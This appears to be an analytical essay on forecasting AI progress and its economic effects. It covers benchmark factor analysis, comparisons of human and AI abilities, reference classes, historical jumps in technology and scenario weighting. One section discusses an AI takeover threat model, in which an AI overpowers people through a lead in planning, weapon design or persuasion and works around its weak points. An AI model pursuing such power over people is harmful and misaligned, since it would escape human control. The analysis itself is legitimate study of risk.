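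Kearns suspects that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, the number of adjustable values inside a model. Size accounted for 47% of the differences in the factor. When Kearns added size to the analysis and let scores rise along an S-curve instead of a straight line, three factors replaced the general one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

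The details of the thesis support a weaker conclusion. A version that included the S-curve but not model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the S-curve seems to have caused most of the change. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the raw scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Models of the same size evidently differ in how well they perform overall.

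Even if training scale explained the whole factor, the factor could still reflect ability. Practice explains much of the difference between pianists because it makes them better at the piano. A forecaster needs to know whether the skills AI gains from training carry over to tasks that developers did not train it for.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, many tasks depend on one underlying ability, so a model that improves at maths also gets better at planning and at writing contracts. In a "contingent" world, these abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Scores on tests of different abilities would rise together in both worlds.

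The second-largest pattern in Epoch AI's data is a little evidence for the contingent world. Models at one end of it are good at long computer tasks and relatively bad at images and advanced maths. A colleague of the author recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's model family, which had concentrated on coding. The pattern is only borderline statistically significant. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent world, though that spending would make sense even if the benefits spread widely.

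The difference matters for jobs. In a deep world, AI could often do new kinds of work from the start. In a contingent world, somebody would first have to collect the data and pay for the training, though this might not take long.

### People and AI on the same tests

AI models can have very uneven abilities even when a single general factor explains most of the differences in their test scores. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a test of facts and 10, 20 and 30 on a test of puzzles. The two tests correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variation, yet every model is far worse at puzzles than at facts. A person who scores 40 on facts and 95 on puzzles would rank below all three models on one test and above them on the other, so they have no single place in the models' ranking. Mitchell can therefore be right that AI abilities are jagged, even though models that do well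 on one test tend to do well on others.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into this problem when it tried to add people to the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles and little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many models do the reverse. To fit people on a single scale, the lab left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, in effect giving those abilities a weight of zero. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), it put them back and estimated four abilities separately.

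| Ability | Examples of tests | Best AI models in late August 2026 | When the trend would pass higher human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI | Probably above average people, below experts | Experts by spring 2027; top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Long tasks | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
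| Older question-and-answer tests | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unknown, because nobody had tested the newest models | No forecast |

The dates are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below the average person on puzzles. The models' lead in science may also reflect memory more than research ability. Specialists with doctorates scored 43% on one chemistry test and the best model scored 81%, probably because the test covered far more chemistry than any one specialist remembers.

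Even people and models with equal scores can have different abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues used a game in which players open boxes to look for hidden tokens and try not to reopen boxes needlessly. The eleven people tested had trouble remembering their moves, averaging 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the record but had trouble using information in front of them. Some scored almost zero on the hardest picture version, and GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of what was already in the picture.

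Even the ranking of two AI models on a single test can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and 18 incorrectly, and responds "I don't know" to the other 12. Another answers 60 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and responds "I don't know" to the other 38. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the first model scores higher. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, the second scores higher, by 58 to 52. Someone brainstorming ideas might reasonably prefer the first model, while a pharmacist checking doses might prefer the second.

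### Can a lopsided mind still overpower us?

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement agrees with the critics that intelligence cannot be reduced to a single number, and accepts that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But it argues that humans far outdo chimpanzees even though animal intelligence also has many dimensions, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

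*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes a similar defence using a parody called *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The parody "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size might mean height, weight or volume and nobody has agreed which. The proof is absurd because a cargo ship is larger than a person by any of these measures. But a giraffe is taller than a hippopotamus and usually weighs less, so neither is clearly larger. The parody rebuts the claim that superhuman AI is impossible because intelligence has many dimensions, but it leaves open whether future AI will surpass humans on all of those dimensions or only some.

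The supplement's argument doesn't require AI to be better than people at everything. A chimpanzee is probably better than most people at choosing a safe route through the treetops, but this hasn't protected chimpanzees from us. An AI system could be worse than people at many things and still overpower them if it were far enough ahead in the abilities that decide a conflict, such as planning, inventing weapons or persuading people to help. This is a good answer to Kelly because it shows that uneven abilities don't guarantee safety. It doesn't show that AI will gain such a lead, and the comparison with chimpanzees is a single case in which much of people's advantage came from shared knowledge.

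A weakness in one ability can still matter if a plan depends on that ability. If a project has 20 steps, each using a different ability, a system with a 99% chance of success at every step would complete it 82% of the time. If its chance at just one step were 10%, it would succeed only about 8% of the time. In the discussion of *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says he expects even very capable AI to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb, and to run into trouble with them when it attempts something really big. But he also thinks AI would learn to avoid its weak points, much as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. It might use another program for the difficult step, or pay a person to do it.

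### Which forecasts need a single scale?

Some scales only rank things, while others also measure how far apart they are. Football fans may agree that one player is better than another without having any unit for how much better. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that measures of AI can usually show which of two models is better, but that the size of the gap depends on the choice of formula.

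On the Epoch AI index, moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of progress, and moving from 27% to 88% counts as three. These distances depend on the S-curve Epoch AI chose, and other curves fit the scores about as well. AI progress looks fairly steady on that index, while METR's time horizons rise sharply over the same period. If task length were the true measure of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined.

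| Forecast | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| AI will take over a certain kind of freelance work | Quality and cost on those projects |
| AI will speed up AI research | Performance on each research task, especially the slowest |
| AI will do nearly all paid work | Success on every task in a list, with no weights |
| AI could overpower humanity | A large lead in the abilities that decide a conflict, with a way around any weak ones |
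| AI will pass the human range quickly because the range is narrow | A single scale with meaningful distances |
| Doubling intelligence will multiply economic growth | A single scale with a true zero, so that "double" means something |

Most forecasts about work belong in the first three rows, so the critics' arguments barely affect them. A firm deciding whether to replace its bookkeepers can test AI on bookkeeping without comparing its intelligence with an animal's. Forecasters can even describe an intelligence explosion without the scale, as a loop in which AI research produces better AI researchers, because they can measure how much faster the research goes.

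The claim that human intelligence spans a narrow range depends on the distances between people on the scale, which a ranking doesn't determine. Someone could stretch or squeeze the distance between the least and most gifted people without changing anyone's rank, and AI would then appear to cross the human range slowly or quickly. The time AI takes to cross that range can be measured on particular tasks, and it varies. The Policy Lab estimates that AI was already ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge when it had barely reached the average person on puzzles.

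## Which past cases should a forecast of AI rely on?

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 50-year-old man is to die within ten years. He smokes, but he also runs marathons. Among male smokers of his age, 10% die within ten years, and among male marathon runners, 2%. The insurer could look only at smokers who run marathons, but it has records of just six, too few to be much use. This is the *reference class problem*. Every event belongs to many classes, different classes give different forecasts, and choosing a closer match usually leaves fewer cases.

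AI belongs to many classes too. It is the latest in a line of computing products and a general-purpose technology like electricity, and it may also be the start of an economic revolution or a new kind of mind. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for how it spreads. He argues that all three comparisons are right at once. Someone preparing for several kinds of effect can use all three, but someone who needs a single figure for economic growth has to choose a class or combine several, because the Industrial Revolution transformed growth while nuclear weapons hardly affected it.

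### What people mean by "the outside view"

Arguments over the right reference class easily reach a stalemate. A sceptic says AI is a new technology, and new technologies take decades to spread. An enthusiast says AI will begin the next of Hanson's eras, in each of which the economy grew far faster than in the one before. Both can call their forecast the outside view and accuse the other of relying too much on the details of AI. There have been no earlier AI transformations that could settle the matter.

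Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, advises people to stop saying "outside view" and say which method they mean. He had heard people use the phrase for extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He estimates that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He likes reference classes, but he thinks people use the phrase to give guesswork the good reputation that reference classes have.

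He also separates reference classes from analogies, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, the British government's 172 roads are a reference class, while farming and industry are only an analogy for AI. One reviewer of the post thinks banning the phrase goes too far. The reviewer argues that words such as "truth" and "capitalism" are still useful even though people misuse them, and would rather ask people what they mean. Another reader still uses the phrase for reasoning from patterns instead of mechanisms, but agrees that the phrase made Hanson's model sound better supported than it was.

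Naming the method makes clear what each side has to defend, which for AI is mostly a claim about what kind of thing AI is. It doesn't establish which reference class is right.

### A technology or a new supply of workers?

If people adopt AI as factories adopted the electric motor, the best guides are steam, electricity and computers, whose effects took decades to appear. If AI is instead a new supply of workers and inventors who can find and learn jobs on their own, the history of population and ideas is a better guide, and economic growth could accelerate again.

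In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues for comparing future AI to new workers. He thinks the words "labor" and "capital" mislead economists, who count people as labour and machines as capital, and are used to capital that sits idle until somebody finds a use for it. The future AI he describes could run a company, do research or learn an unfamiliar job on its own. Though not human, it would behave much more like labour than like a motor.

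*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, also by Byrnes, starts from two principles that economists have good evidence for. The first is that when the population grows, wages may dip for a while, but labour keeps its value because people find new productive things to do. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product grows, its price may rise for a while, but makers then learn to produce it more cheaply. AI that could do a person's whole job would be both labour and a manufactured product.

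Suppose a year of AI work is worth $50,000 to employers and costs $30,000 in chips and electricity. Companies will keep adding AI workers as long as each one is profitable. If the work keeps its value while the cost keeps falling, each new AI worker is more profitable than the last, and growth becomes explosive. Otherwise, either the value of the work falls towards the cost of running AI, which would pull human wages down too, or the cost stops falling, perhaps because energy or chips run short. Anyone who expects AI workers but only ordinary growth should therefore explain which of these two they expect.

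An economics professor who replied to Byrnes's post agreed that colleagues tend to assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool. The professor would divide production into physical work and information processing instead of labour and capital. But economists may leave AI entrepreneurs out of their forecasts because they don't expect anyone to build them, which would be a disagreement about technology rather than a confusion over words. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Karger and colleagues told economists to assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, their median growth forecast was still only 3.5%.

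Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" is the best-known version of the view that AI is something people adopt. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) defend a different version in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. A language model condenses an enormous amount of text, much as a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the work of millions of earlier letter writers.

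Farrell and colleagues compare AI to cultural technologies such as print. They stress that these technologies affect society differently from steam or electricity, so the comparison leads to a different forecast. Advances in printing helped spread the ideas behind the French Revolution. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. Yet Muehlhauser's charts of income and life expectancy show no visible effect from printing. If AI is like print, it could transform politics, science and culture while economic growth barely changes for generations.

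*AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of the same authors, describes AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that depended on new institutions as well as new engines. It calls the consequences impossible to predict, though researchers can study them as they happen. This comparison is therefore more useful for deciding what to watch than for estimating growth.

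The claim that large models mainly reorganise what people have already written has become much harder to defend since March 2025. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. Nobody had written those solutions down for a model to summarise. Farrell and colleagues accepted that artificial systems might one day match people's ability to discover things, but thought existing systems were very far from it. Print is still a reasonable guide to what happens when people read, write and search through AI, but a poor guide to AI that does research.

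### What would tell them apart?

Makrehchi proposes five tests for whether AI is continuing the pattern of earlier technologies or breaking with it. Two are directly relevant to this dispute: whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight, and whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. The table adds some others.

| What to watch | Favours a technology people adopt | Favours a new supply of workers |
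|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI into a firm | Staff spend years redesigning the work | AI does most of the redesign |
| New kinds of job | People do them first | AI does them from the start |
| AI research | Progress depends on human researchers | AI develops its successors with little help |
| Cheaper AI | Firms hire people to work with it | Firms use more AI, and wages fall towards its cost |

The evidence so far is mixed. METR's finding that AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic favours the new-workers view, but employment favours the technology view. In June 2026 an economist on Dwarkesh Podcast said that the share of potential American workers with jobs was the highest since a peak in 2000. The economist also warned that such predictions are very hard, citing David Ricardo, who worried about machines in the early 19th century and did not foresee the new jobs in services.

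AI could also fit both descriptions at once. A software company might use it as a large extra workforce while a hospital spends ten years learning to use it safely. A forecaster would then need to know how much of the economy resembles each.

### Many narrow cases or a few broad ones?

The arrivals of farming and industry are directly relevant to how much AI might change society, but they are only two cases. Forecasters can find far more cases by asking a narrower question. For example, AI Impacts asked how often technological progress suddenly jumps ahead of its trend, to help judge whether AI progress might do the same.

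The researchers examined 38 trends and measured each jump in years of normal progress. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 a year, then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would normally have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years, called those of more than a century "large", and judged whether each jump clearly broke with the earlier trend.

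| | Jumps of more than ten years | Jumps of more than a century | Jumps of more than a century that clearly broke the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events, including the atomic bomb, caused the 14 jumps in the last column. Over about a thousand years, earlier explosives had gone from half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

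About a third of the trends contained a large, clear jump, but the researchers were looking for jumps. They began with inventions that seemed likely to have caused one, including some suggested by the public, and then chose measures to fit. AI Impacts therefore treats the result as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. If the 38 trends had been a random sample, 12 out of 38 would have put the true share between about 19% and 47%. A result of one out of two would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 90%. A larger sample reduces the error from chance but not the error from choosing unusual cases.

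The count also depends on which growth curve is expected. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships were growing at a steady rate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of the same research, notes that warships had been growing more like a hyperbola. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola reaches infinite size in the late 1860s, but it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

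A jump in one measure can also matter very little. The *Great Eastern*, for example, never filled its holds and lost money for years. Penicillin, by contrast, caused no jump in any measure of syphilis that the researchers checked. Neither of the two AI trends they examined, chess and image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years' progress.

Grace also explains how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete with ocean liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one crossed the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI could follow a similar path if its reliability improves gradually until firms can leave it unsupervised, and many then adopt it at once. The study makes that possibility more plausible, but it doesn't show how much the economy would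 grow afterwards.

### Giving weights to three classes

A forecaster who can't choose between classes of past cases can weight each class by the probability that growth under AI will match what it suggests. In this example, a technology that people adopt brings growth of 2.5% a year, the median forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Another industrial revolution brings 4%, close to the figure Ye and colleagues used. A new supply of workers brings 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

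| Technology (2.5%) | Industrial revolution (4%) | New workers (30%) | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 8.3% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 12.2% |

Starting from the second row, moving 20 percentage points from technology to an industrial revolution adds only 0.3 points to average growth, while moving 10 percentage points from technology to new workers adds 2.75. Disagreement about whether AI resembles electricity or steam may therefore hardly affect average growth, but even a small disagreement about new workers changes it a great deal.

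With weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, the most likely growth rate is 2.5%, and none of the three classes gives a rate near the average of 5.6%. The forecast also depends on whether the forecaster averages growth rates or the sizes the economy would reach. An economy that grew by 5.6% a year would be about three times as large after 20 years. Averaging the sizes under each class, with the same weights, gives an economy about 21 times as large. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance of growth at 30%, which would make the economy 190 times as large.

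New evidence should change the weights according to how much better it fits one class than another. For example, METR found that AI has probably sped up AI research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of seeing such a speed-up by now was 20% if AI is a technology, 30% if it is another industrial revolution and 80% if it is a new supply of workers. The chance for a technology is well above zero because a new training method could produce the same speed-up.

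| Class | Weight before | Chance of the observation | Weight × chance | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 70% | 20% | 14% | 50% |
| Industrial revolution | 20% | 30% | 6% | 21% |
| New workers | 10% | 80% | 8% | 29% |
| Total | 100% | | 28% | 100% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 28%. Average growth rises from 5.6% to 10.7%. Steady employment in 2026 would have a much smaller effect, because it was likely whichever class is right. If steady employment had a 95% chance under the technology class, 90% under the industrial revolution class and 70% under the new workers class, the weight on new workers would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

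Kokotajlo warns that results from forecasting tournaments do not support combining different methods with weights chosen by intuition. A weighted average can't correct poor weights, but it can still show which disagreements affect the forecast.

### Why people start from different weights

Fisher and Severini argue that the debate depends on three questions that technical knowledge alone can't answer. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we would recognise it. The second is how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast technology. Acemoglu deliberately looks no more than ten years ahead, while Kurzweil extends a curve that begins at the Big Bang. The third is whether new ideas will overcome bottlenecks faster than new bottlenecks appear. People expect acceleration or stagnation depending on how they answer this last question.

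Asking experts doesn't remove the influence of these beliefs. Fisher and Severini point out that Bostrom relied on expert surveys in *Superintelligence* after rejecting Kurzweil's argument from long-run acceleration. But only 31% of the people asked replied, and about 68% of the participants came from conferences run by the survey's organisers. Many participants may already have believed in the kind of acceleration that Bostrom was trying not to rely on.

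Fisher and Severini reached their conclusion by reading arguments, without measuring what changes people's minds. The survey by Karger and colleagues supports their conclusion, because it traced most of the disagreement among experts to beliefs about what capable AI would do to an economy. Technical facts still matter. For example, AI that solves open mathematical problems partly answers the question about intelligence outside biology.

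They also argue that people who expect a transformation have a hard case to make, because all three of their beliefs must be true. If a forecaster gives each belief a 70% chance of being right and treats them as independent, the chance that all three are right is 34%. That is far too low to call the transformation inevitable, but very high by the standards of the growth table. Fisher and Severini add that believing in such AI can help bring it about, because governments and companies that think it is inevitable have a strong reason to race for it.

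### How recent AI forecasts turned out

Forecasters can at least check how well people have predicted AI so far. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

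| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
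| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open maths problem | Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparent solution in September 2026, not yet formally validated when Todd wrote |

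Todd's explanation of his own errors shows how giving two trends equal weight can lead to a bad forecast. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, so those forecasts were too low.

Other forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on most other tests too, although they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skill. The errors that Todd found are also closer to one surprise than to six independent ones, because a single trend that ran faster than expected would make forecasts of maths, programming and revenue too low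 at the same time.

They are also only indirect evidence about AI's effect on society. A test score measures what AI can do, not how much firms use it. Revenue is more direct evidence, because it shows that customers think AI is worth paying for, but it measures what they spend, not how much more they produce. Revenue of a hundred billion dollars a year is also less than 0.1% of world output. Forecasters who badly underestimated AI's progress have so far predicted its effects well. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

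Suppose a forecaster expected AI to reach a certain level of ability in 2032 and to transform the economy 20 years later, in 2052. If AI reaches that level in 2027 instead, the forecast for the economy should move to 2047. To shorten the 20-year gap as well, the forecaster would need evidence about adoption, such as firms built around AI taking customers from older ones.
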